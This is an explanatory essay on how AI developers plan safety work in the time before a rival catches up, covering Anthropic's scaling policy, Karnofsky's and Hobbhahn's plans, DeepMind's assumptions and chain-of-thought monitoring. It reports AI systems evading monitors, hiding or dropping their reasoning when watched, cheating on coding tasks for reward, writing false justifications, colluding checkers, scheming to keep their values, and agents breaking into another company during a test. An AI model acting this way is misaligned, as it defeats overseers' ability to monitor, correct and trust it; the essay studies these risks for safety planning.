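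AI systems could also be doing a great deal of a company's research before either promise to delay takes effect. In version 3.0, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic explained in April that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

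Anthropic had another reason for changing the policy. As GovAI explains, declaring under the old policy that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The new policy reduces that incentive, but if a significant lead obliges Anthropic to delay, the company probably now has an incentive to conclude that its lead is not significant.

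Anthropic has placed some checks on this kind of reasoning. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

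### The same developer with 24, 6 and 3 months

The hypothetical developer has a model that may be able to automate research, and a careless rival will release a similar one in 24, 6 or 3 months. Karnofsky and Hobbhahn listed safety steps without assigning them to particular months, so the allocation below is an inference from the few durations they gave.

With 24 months, the developer can attempt most of what Karnofsky proposed. In his February 2022 example, a lab needed at least another year to align its virtual scientist with confidence, so it would finish with up to a year to spare. It could repeatedly search for situations that make the model misbehave, retrain it and test it again. It could build more limited systems first and use them to help with stronger ones. It could also try to read and alter the model's internal states, which Karnofsky listed among Magma's key tools in *How might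 we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022), though researchers could do little of this then. It might even have time to compare the model with a careful rival's and release whichever was better aligned, as Lifland and Siegmann suggested.

Hobbhahn thought even two or three years would probably be too short to carry out everything that a well-known report on protecting model weights recommends for its highest level of security. A developer that starts this work only when its model is ready has started too late in all three cases.

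A six-month delay is too short for the year of alignment work. The developer may manage a few rounds of testing and retraining, but it will probably end up with a model it doesn't fully trust. It could keep that model inside the company under tight restrictions and use it for safety research. Hobbhahn described a similar use, in which a model would compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. To do that in six months, the model would have to work at 200 times the human pace. Doing it in three months would take 400 times the human pace, unless the company lets the research continue while it builds the next system.

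Hobbhahn wanted a company's security staff to have each new model for about three months before its release, so that they could strengthen the company's defences and try out attacks. That work alone would take up a three-month delay, so everything else would have to happen alongside it. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the board getting it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. If the developer followed that timetable from the start of the delay, it would have about eight weeks left to act on the reviewers' findings, and fixing one serious problem by retraining could easily take that long.

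So the developer would have to prepare most of Hobbhahn's essential measures before the three months began. Without good training data and a lot of tuning, for example, his automatic monitors will miss bad behaviour or raise too many false alarms. He also wanted restrictions that would work even if the model were scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). He gave lower priority to fundamental research such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because he thought it was too risky to depend on in so short a time.

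With a shorter delay, the developer must do much of the safety work earlier, when it may not yet feel any urgency. The developer also depends more on catching a misaligned model while it is misbehaving, because there is less time to make the model trustworthy.

### The objection that Magma is too well-meaning

A planner who assumes that the leading company means well may have left out the hardest part of the problem. That company might be careless or hungry for power, or its executives might be decent people who talk themselves into whatever suits the company. Much of Karnofsky's advice relies on Magma's judgement, and a self-interested company could cite inaction risk to excuse almost any release.

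Even a well-intentioned developer like Magma might struggle to hold back a deployment. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* (2022), Lifland and Siegmann expected decision-makers to find it hard to resist deploying an advanced system, because prestige probably influences most of them. They suggested giving more prestige to companies that hold back potentially dangerous models. They also thought all existing companies were probably investing far too little in safety, which is some evidence against treating any of them as Magma.

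Karnofsky defended his optimistic setup on the grounds that it brings more strategies to light. It is a reasonable starting point, because a planner has to know what a willing company should do before asking how to get an unwilling one to do it. He also considered what would change if Magma and IAIA trusted each other less. Magma might keep to steps that don't need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might act against Magma. This analysis is much less helpful if Magma's own leaders are the problem.

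The commenter who questioned the pressure to race proposed making some plans for futures in which all the leading companies care about safety and developing other methods for futures in which they don't. Meanwhile, people could try to get the companies to care. On this view, the nearcast is one part of a larger plan, and assuming that companies care does harm only if everybody works on that part. Greenblatt's Plan D shows what a plan for an uncooperative company might look like. It is written for a few employees and doesn't require their employer to behave well, though they still need its permission to use the computing power.

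In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, the objection concerned a real company. In his 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky took "significant responsibility" for the move away from hard commitments and said he had pushed for it. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause alone under some conditions, and he held the company responsible for that impression. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

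One critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, because a pause then really depends on whether its leaders think it is a good idea. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the old promise. A third complained that few people had mentioned the money that Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain when the company went public.

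Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He also said that voluntary pauses had never been his main hope. In his earlier writing on conditional commitments, he had wanted companies' policies to build a consensus that would lead to regulation. Any long delay would then come mainly from the government, as it does in Greenblatt's Plan B.

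His replies fairly defend his own consistency, since he had written about escape clauses in 2024. But they don't answer the critics' main point, that Anthropic's leaders still decide whether the conditions for a delay have been met. External reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no veto.

Karnofsky and his critics also disagreed about how far a developer can change the length of delay available to it. He wrote that political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped, and he feared that companies could do harm by asking for too much. A critic answered that political will depends partly on what the leading developers say in public, and that Anthropic should tell people a pause is possible and desirable. Another commenter thought the company was already doing quite a lot by publishing its risks and inviting outside scrutiny.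 This disagreement matters more than most of the technical choices a developer could make within a fixed delay. On Greenblatt's figures, enough political will to move from Plan C to Plan B would replace a lead of two to nine months with one to three years for safety work.

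## Today's training methods as a planning assumption

A developer can use a few months of delay well only if it knows roughly what kind of system it has to make safe. For Magma, Karnofsky assumed that network designs might change, but that models would still learn by trial and error and their inner workings would remain opaque. He used "trial and error" loosely, since each trial in training also yields information about how to adjust the model.

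This assumption, current-paradigm continuity, lets a planner describe failures concretely. Karnofsky noted that most earlier writing on alignment dealt with problems facing any AI system, such as how to formalise the values people care about most. Cotra could instead follow one model through training and identify the step at which human judges would reward a lie. Researchers can look for that failure in existing models and test remedies long before any model is dangerous.

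A plan that assumes one kind of training may be useless for another. If Magma switched to a method without human judges, Cotra's advice about better judging would no longer help. A planner can guard against this by defining today's methods more broadly, but that makes it harder to predict what will fail.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which defended a broad version of this assumption at length. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how the company meant to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assumed that the current paradigm would remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They defined this paradigm as using more computation and data, turning these into abilities through learning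 and search, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. The definition covers language models and agents that combine a language model with tools, but not systems that barely learn or emulations of uploaded human minds.

The assumption could fail if progress stalls or a new paradigm takes over. Shah and colleagues argued that progress need not stall, because the growth in computation and data and the improvement in algorithms that had driven it could plausibly continue at recent rates until 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use or solar power had grown at their peaks. They relied on an analysis by Sevilla and colleagues of four possible bottlenecks: electricity, chips, data, and the minimum time a calculation takes to pass through a network. None seemed likely to prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000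 times the computation of GPT-4, an increase that takes between six and seven years at fourfold annual growth.

It is less certain that more computation will keep producing more capable models. Shah and colleagues thought it would be surprising if this stopped, but based that view mainly on the past record.

They argued against expecting a new paradigm, since companies had invested heavily in chips and staff suited to current methods and had little reason to fund alternatives while those methods kept delivering. They also knew of no alternative that came close to current methods. They conceded that rising costs might push companies towards cheaper approaches, and that science has had many paradigm shifts. Their argument works better against an outside challenger than against a shift that starts inside a leading company, because that company could use many of the same staff and chips for the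 new method.

Shah and colleagues wrote that if progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. If a new paradigm took over, they wrote, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink the whole approach.

The other four assumptions concern how far and how fast AI will advance. One is that AI will not stop at human ability. It had already passed it in chess, where the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024 and no human has ever exceeded 2882. AI systems were also becoming more general, and Shah and colleagues found no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level, so they didn't want to rely on human supervisors alone.

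They also assumed that timelines are uncertain and may be short, with powerful AI plausible by 2030. Forecasts differ widely and can change quickly. A 2022 survey of AI experts gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2060 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

The next assumption is that AI could speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues illustrated this with a simple growth model. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and let $A$ be the efficiency of their software. Research effort then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to

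$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as $A$ rises. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates even without more chips. Estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ don't settle whether this would happen. The figure for computer chess is 0.83, about one standard error below 1. Median estimates for four other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computation that experiments need, so it overestimates growth.

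The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general abilities won't make large jumps unless the computation, data or research effort behind them does. This is separate from continuity of the paradigm. Abilities could still leap ahead within a few months if automated research suddenly multiplied the effort. To support the assumption, Shah and colleagues cited evidence that large jumps are rare in the history of technology. They also found only a few tasks on which models had gone straight from guessing to more than 90% accuracy, and the two examples they described each involved about ten times as much training computation. Scores on broad benchmarks were fairly predictable over a tenfold increase in computation, but with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin for a company deciding how much security its next model needs.

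Approximate continuity allows DeepMind to test its safety measures as it goes and plan only for the next few stages. Shah and colleagues thought some major unforeseen problem would very likely appear if AI went from chatbots to making all human work obsolete in a single step. Karnofsky's scenario comes closer to such a step because he wanted to study one large decision.

### Measures for the existing pipeline

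Since powerful AI might arrive soon, Shah and colleagues wanted an "anytime" approach of measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training and deployment process. They derived several of these from the current paradigm. A system that learns needs an accurate signal of which actions are good, even once it is more capable than its judges. DeepMind hopes to produce this signal with AI help, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

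Such careful judging takes a lot of resources and covers only situations that come up in training, so DeepMind also wants to search for situations in which a model fails and train it on those. After deployment, a monitor that takes little compute would check everything the model does and pass the most suspicious cases to a better monitor. In case the model is misaligned anyway, the company would limit its access to other systems, as it might with an employee it didn't trust.

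Shah and colleagues left slower research, including formal methods and the mathematical theory of agents, out of the approach, although they thought it deserved investment. This is a reasonable choice for a company that might need its plan within five years, but it leaves the company with fewer alternatives if the paradigm changes.

DeepMind's use of the assumption doesn't by itself show that the assumption came from the nearcasts. It was common, and any company has practical reasons to plan around the methods it already uses. The word "anytime" recalls Karnofsky's "anytime alignment" of February 2022, but computer scientists had long used it for algorithms that can give a usable answer whenever someone stops them. Shah and colleagues cited Cotra's article, one of Karnofsky's sources, for the idea that a model might play the training game, but their reference list has no entry for Karnofsky.

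### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave implicit

Shah and colleagues thought their approach was closest to one Anthropic published in 2023, though they put more emphasis on security, monitoring and training models to behave well in unfamiliar situations. They wrote that OpenAI focused on automating alignment research, which they themselves saw more as a way to speed up the work than as its main aim.

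OpenAI relied on the assumption without defending it at such length. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how training and architecture affect people's ability to monitor a model through its written reasoning. It draws conclusions about what will happen "as we scale toward more intelligent systems". Those conclusions hold only if OpenAI reaches such systems by scaling up methods like the ones it studied. But the paper examines how particular changes of method affect this safeguard, which may help a planner more than a general argument that the paradigm will last.

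The assumption is less explicit in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold for a highly capable model is based on how much the model could speed up AI progress, not on how it was trained, so the threshold would still apply if training methods changed. But Anthropic's arguments that a particular model is safe might no longer hold, because tests designed for today's models could miss the dangers of models trained differently.

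### Reasoning models and Hobbhahn's condition

In the nearcast, models were trained mainly on human approval. By January 2025, when Hobbhahn wrote his plan, attention had moved to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers improve it with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. Cotra's recipe already included reinforcement learning and automatic scores, so this was a change within the same paradigm. But planners now had models whose reasoning people could at least partly read, which Karnofsky's scenario lacked.

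Hobbhahn thought this was very lucky and asked developers to preserve it. He wanted the chain of thought to be legible, meaning that a person can directly understand it, and faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the reasons for the model's actions. A legible chain is not faithful if the model does much of its real reasoning elsewhere. He thought it would be foolish to give up legible and faithful chains if the penalty for keeping them was less than, say, a factor of two.

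The rest of his plan depended on whether this part of today's methods stayed the same. If it did, his main defence would be to monitor the model's reasoning and actions closely. If large amounts of reinforcement learning made the reasoning unreadable, he would rely mainly on control measures that assume the model may be scheming without revealing it.

His condition is much narrower than DeepMind's assumption. A company could keep scaling up learning and search, as Shah and colleagues expected, and still end up with models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Unlike the survival of the current training paradigm, though, readable reasoning is partly a company's choice.

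Shah and colleagues also saw value in monitoring a model's chain of thought, citing experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read it was much better at catching models that cheated on tasks than one that saw only their actions. They expected reasoning to stay fairly readable by default, since models first learn from text that people wrote. But they warned that if developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

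### Objections to relying on readable reasoning

One commenter asked how Hobbhahn could know that a chain of thought accurately reflects a model's reasons. People tend to judge this by common sense, as they do with another person's explanation. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense wasn't good enough. He suggested comparing a model's results with and without a chain of thought, or changing the logic of the chain to see whether the model's answer changes.

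In a study published that April and summarised in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. They then checked whether the models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

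A chain of thought can clearly leave out what determined an answer, but the hint test may exaggerate the problem. In 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Using a hint silently is also probably easier for a model than working out a long, complicated plan without writing any of it down.

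Another commenter predicted that models would eventually perform much better if they didn't reason in words, though perhaps not by 2027. The commenter had in mind Coconut, Meta's method in which a model passes internal numerical states from one step to the next. Shah and colleagues also thought such reasoning might bring significant gains. If it made models ten times more efficient, a company would have to accept a huge disadvantage to meet Hobbhahn's condition, and he had assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

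Readable reasoning can be costly even without a rival method. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

A third commenter thought Hobbhahn was too gloomy about what would happen if developers skipped any of his essential measures. The commenter believed that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research would very likely not be scheming successfully, as long as its reasoning stayed faithful and readable and developers monitored it well. Hobbhahn accepted that skipping a measure wouldn't make catastrophe nearly certain, and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

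### Can developers still monitor the reasoning?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described monitoring a model's chain of thought as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions might affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the co-authors, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

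In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were mostly bad at changing how they reason when told to. This is reassuring because a model with little control over its chain of thought will have difficulty writing one that misleads a monitor.

The results were much worse for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released that September. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported figures from OpenAI's tests, which covered more than 13,000 tasks. When its chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra obeyed instructions to change how it reasoned in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks,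 it used its tools without writing any chain of thought.

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade them. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In its system card, OpenAI also reported no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

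Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Exame reported that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent Codex.

Safety experts were alarmed partly by Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything (Fortune, 2026). Several were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if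 OpenAI didn't.

A looped Transformer still counts as a current method under both Karnofsky's and DeepMind's definitions, but it weakens one of DeepMind's reasons for deferring work on the possibility that a model's goals might drift as it reasons during use. Shah and colleagues argued that current architectures can train quickly in parallel only by giving up some capacity for long sequences of dependent steps, so reasoning powerful enough to cause such drift might not arise without significant architectural innovation. Looping is roughly that kind of innovation, though it is not evidence that Astra's goals drift.

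OpenAI's November study suggests that monitoring may become harder even if no company chooses an unreadable design. The researchers measured this indirectly, by testing how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control the chain they write. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

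They called both measures imperfect, and Inc. Russia reported that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Still, scaling ordinarily improves text prediction, and DeepMind expects scaling to continue. The continuity that Hobbhahn's plan relies on could therefore gradually undermine the plan's first condition.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own testing of models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

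Letting a monitor read a model's full chain of thought can make it worse at catching violations. Exame described a simulation in which AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or give the number of cases. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped a monitor, so a developer has to test each combination of model and monitor instead of assuming that more text is better.

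In September, OpenAI still called preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, also called for the work to continue, according to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking company policy and sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, not for raising safety concerns.

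Financial Express reported that OpenAI is also investigating monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Hobbhahn had recommended simple versions in January 2025. He thought a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost, but he also thought nobody had yet tried very hard to make them work.

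## From a list of alignment measures to staged checklists

Monitoring is only one of the things a developer can do in its few months. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022) lists the measures Karnofsky thought Magma could try, which he set out after long conversations with Cotra and the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. Later planners kept much of his list. They mostly added an order of priority, deadlines for a developer to be ready, and some idea of what it must show before it may continue.

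### The 2022 list

Karnofsky wanted Magma's systems to have four properties:

- Value-alignment means pursuing what people would want the system to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and why. A value-aligned system wouldn't raise a company's profits through a fraud that the owners would reject if they knew about it.
- Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. Before following a system's plan, Magma could ask whether a particular person would end up safe, well informed and free from unusual manipulation.
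- Corrigibility means letting people alter the system or shut it down. A corrigible system would stop halfway through a profitable project if its operators asked it to.
- Legibility means actively helping people to understand the system's reasoning. Suppose someone wants a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as existing ones. An illegible system would issue baffling instructions to factory workers and point out that its instructions had worked before. A legible one would explain the engineering so well that a team could build the panel without it.

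Value-alignment looked hardest to train, since people don't know what they would want if they understood far more. The other three properties are easier to define, but judges can reward only what looks honest or corrigible. For example, a system that looks corrigible might accept being switched off only as long as it can't prevent it. Karnofsky saw no method that would clearly produce any of the four properties, so he suggested trying for all of them, as far as time allowed.

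He divided the work into four tasks, beginning with accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding the right behaviour. In his example, an AI writes a program that seems to work but also corrupts the testing environment, so that the program appears to perform better than it does. Reviewers who reward it are training the AI to look for tricks they won't notice. They could instead break the program into small pieces and check each one, have another AI argue that the program is faulty, or put much more effort into every judgement.

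The next task is to make good behaviour hold up outside training, because a deployed system may get chances to seize power that it never had before. Magma can use adversarial training, searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalising it. It might let an AI temporarily take complete control of its reward signal, then train that behaviour out. The AI may come to suspect that every such opportunity is a trick. Karnofsky also worried that a capable enough AI would learn to tell the tricks from real opportunities. He was more hopeful about a speculative version in which researchers simulate inputs they can't produce. For example, they might find out how GPT-3 would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody had such a proof.

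Preventing exploits, his third task, covers weaknesses in people as well as in computers. Magma should know which staff an AI could blackmail and train supervisors to resist methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims. It might also ask an AI for a readable guide to making a new technology instead of letting the AI manufacture it.

Magma uses the last task, testing and threat assessment, to check whether the others are working. For example, it could put 100 times the usual effort into examining a program that its normal process had approved.

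Several tools support all four tasks. Magma could read and alter a model's internal states, or build limited systems, such as ones that don't plan far ahead. It could also have AI systems with different abilities and incentives check one another. Because a checker's reasoning resembles that of the system it checks, it may catch a lie that people would miss. But a person still has to decide which of two disagreeing systems is right, and the systems might collude, with one failing to report the other now in return for a reward later. Karnofsky called it a major open question how likely such collusion was to make the checks fail.

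The list has no order, deadlines or pass mark. A company with six months left could not use it to decide whether to work on adversarial training or security. Karnofsky did recognize that timing mattered. He noted that some security work, such as developing a secure operating system, takes much longer than patching particular holes, and he thought it could be very important for people to understand the risks in advance. He described success as a useful system that is very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but he didn't specify which test results would establish that. The list works as a survey of the options, but it leaves most of the decisions to a company's managers.

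### Bowman's three chapters

Bowman arranged the work chronologically. He tied the three chapters of *The Checklist* to AI Safety Levels, which set out how much protection a model needed under Anthropic's policy at the time.

| Chapter | Strongest models | Safety level | Examples of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | 2, 3 or early 4 | Align early transformative AI well enough for research; protect model weights; prepare safety cases; prepare to pause |
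| 2. Transformative AI | Able to replace people in remote work, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | 4 | Defend against the most advanced states; test constantly; treat AI welfare as a major priority |
| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | 5 | None |

The second chapter is also when AI systems take over much of the alignment research. Bowman left the third chapter empty because he hoped that governments and other legitimate institutions would be making the big decisions by then.

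Each chapter serves as a loose deadline. Developers may not notice exactly when the second chapter begins, and it could end abruptly if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. The scheme also assumes that danger rises with capability in a fairly predictable way. Bowman took the goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

Bowman wanted the company to prepare its tests one level ahead, because the protections for each level take a long time to build. By the time its models need level 3 protections, it should have strong tests for level 4, and by level 4 it should have tests for level 5. If the protections take a year to build and the company learns that a model needs them only when it already does, the company must either stop for a year or continue without them. Bowman expected these early tests to seem premature, but he thought it would take many attempts to get them right.

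His security goals also become stricter at each level. Level 3 security should stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model and disabling its safeguards. Level 4 should stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and level 5 should stop even top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. Level 5 would probably involve air gaps (cutting computers off from outside networks), which would make many researchers' work much harder. He also wants to protect the research findings behind the models, which may be harder because a departing employee can remember a finding that fits in a few sentences.

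One commenter thought Bowman's checklist called for the highest security standard too late. The commenter argued that a company needs to withstand top-priority state attacks as soon as AI makes researchers more than five times as productive, and that Bowman's early transformative AI sounds capable of that increase. Bowman put level 5 security in chapter 2, but the goals within a chapter have no order, so a company could follow his checklist and still be vulnerable when its AI reaches that point.

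### Safety cases and the LeCun Test

For level 4, Bowman didn't think Anthropic could list in advance every test that a model must pass. He wanted the company to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

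Suppose a company wants to use a new model for its own research. It might claim that the model can't do serious harm there because monitors would catch any attempt. To support this, it could have experts build a deliberately misaligned model and test whether it gets past the monitors. It would also need evidence that the monitors don't fail on rare but important inputs. If the misaligned model gets past the monitors, or the evidence covers only common inputs, the company can identify which part of its argument failed. This is the main advantage of a safety case over a list of measures, which a company can complete without knowing whether the measures were enough.

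Bowman wanted Anthropic to keep a few draft safety cases and to judge its safety research partly by whether it was likely to contribute to one of them. Other teams would then look for flaws in the finished case, and the board, with help from outsiders, would decide whether to accept it.

Bowman proposed a separate test of the Anthropic policy that contains all these requirements. The LeCun Test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who is sceptical of such dangers. In this thought experiment, another developer adopts a copy of the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about the safety of general AI are mostly nonsense. The policy passes if the developer would still behave safely, or would at least fail in a way that everyone can see. Bowman doubted that Anthropic's policy could pass unless the company committed to defer to trusted outside organisations on whether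 a safety case was good enough. He considered the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address.

Version 3.0 of the policy would probably fail the first half of this test, since a sceptic could easily decide that the company has no "significant lead" and needn't wait. It does better on the second half because it provides for outside reviewers who can disagree in public.

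The commenter who wanted earlier security also didn't see how the safety case for level 4 would work. Bowman hoped for strong evidence from research into the internal workings of models, but the commenter saw less than a 10% chance that this research would reduce the risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. The commenter also doubted that Anthropic's board would provide an independent check. As an example of a reasonable standard, the commenter suggested keeping the risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% throughout level 4, and thought even their own proposals would probably miss it. In his checklist, Bowman specified who should approve a safety case but not how much risk they may accept.

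### Hobbhahn's two layers

Hobbhahn was planning for less time, so he sorted measures by how badly a company needs them. His first layer contains those that seemed absolutely necessary to him: readable reasoning, much better monitoring, restrictions on models that may be scheming, a deeper understanding of scheming, tests, and security. The second layer contains measures that would still reduce the risk substantially, including improvements to existing alignment methods, fundamental research, more openness about companies' plans, and a culture that puts safety first.

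He thought that only militaries, if anyone, had the kind of safety culture he wanted, and that a company probably couldn't build one in two or three years. He compared the whole plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before considering seatbelts or airbags.

Training good properties into a model is the main aim of Karnofsky's 2022 list, but Hobbhahn's plan puts most of it in the second layer. Since Hobbhahn wasn't counting on breakthroughs, he gave priority to noticing and limiting the harm a model might do. Still, existing training methods had worked better than he expected, to the point that models would scheme to protect the values developers had given them. He wanted developers to make sure models stayed corrigible.

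The commenter who found Hobbhahn too gloomy about his first layer also questioned its logic. If leaving out any one of its measures would very likely lead to catastrophe, it is hard to see why the complete plan wouldn't very likely fail too. The commenter thought things might still turn out well without the second-highest level of security, if only by luck.

Hobbhahn replied that he meant an unacceptable risk, not a near-certain catastrophe. This is sensible, but it changes what the layers mean. Whether a measure counts as necessary then depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Hobbhahn didn't give a number. A company that tolerates more risk could move several of his essential measures into the second layer and still claim to agree with him.

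### Catching misalignment and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by an Anthropic researcher, starts by assuming that a company won't know how to reliably align its first human-level systems. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter so that it still reaches the pins.

The company would use existing methods to try to make a pretrained model helpful, harmless and honest. At several points it would look for signs of misalignment in many different ways at once. If it found any, it would look for the cause, undo as much of the training as necessary and try again with a changed method. Once a version passed every check, the company would deploy it gradually and look for the cause again if new warning signs appeared. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change its plans and explain as well as it could why alignment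 seemed out of reach.

Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. It tested unfinished versions of Claude 3.7, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks to earn reward, and partly fixed this by adjusting the model's training.

The approach assumes that the company will reach a version with no warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that this version will very likely be aligned. The researcher thought half a dozen well-built checks should be enough for early human-level systems. As evidence, the essay points out that there had been hardly any naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. But nobody would know about a model that had fooled every test, which weakens this evidence.

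Repeated attempts also create a problem that the essay acknowledges. Each one selects a little for models that can evade the checks. An invented calculation shows how much this depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability $a$. Aligned models always pass, and misaligned ones pass with probability $m$. The chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is then

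$$\frac{(1-a)\,m}{a+(1-a)\,m}.$$

If six independent checks each catch half of the misaligned models, the chance $m$ that a misaligned model passes them all is 1/64. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has only a 1.5% chance of being misaligned, and the company will need about two attempts to get a pass. If only one in a hundred does so, the chance is 61%, and the company will need about 39 attempts. A company whose model passes on the fortieth attempt should therefore be much more worried than one whose model passes on the second. These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If all six miss the same models, $m$ is 1/2, and a model that passes has a 33% chance of being misaligned even when half of all attempts produce an aligned one.

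The researcher thought excellent checks might hold up over thousands of attempts, whereas a company with only two or three checks could be unlucky after a handful. Red teams could try to build a misaligned model that gets past all the checks. This would show that the checks are inadequate if it worked, but would give only indirect evidence of safety if it didn't. The researcher also expected the approach to stop working for systems that reason far better than people, though by then early AI researchers might have found a better one.

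The essay refers to *The Checklist*, and its acknowledgments list Karnofsky first among the people whose discussions informed it. He was working at Anthropic by 2025, so the acknowledgment shows that he discussed the plan, but not that any of it came from his 2022 list.

### Safety cases before training continues

In the earlier plans, safety cases mostly determined whether a company could deploy a model. A model that can break out of a computer system during training may do damage before anyone considers deploying it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

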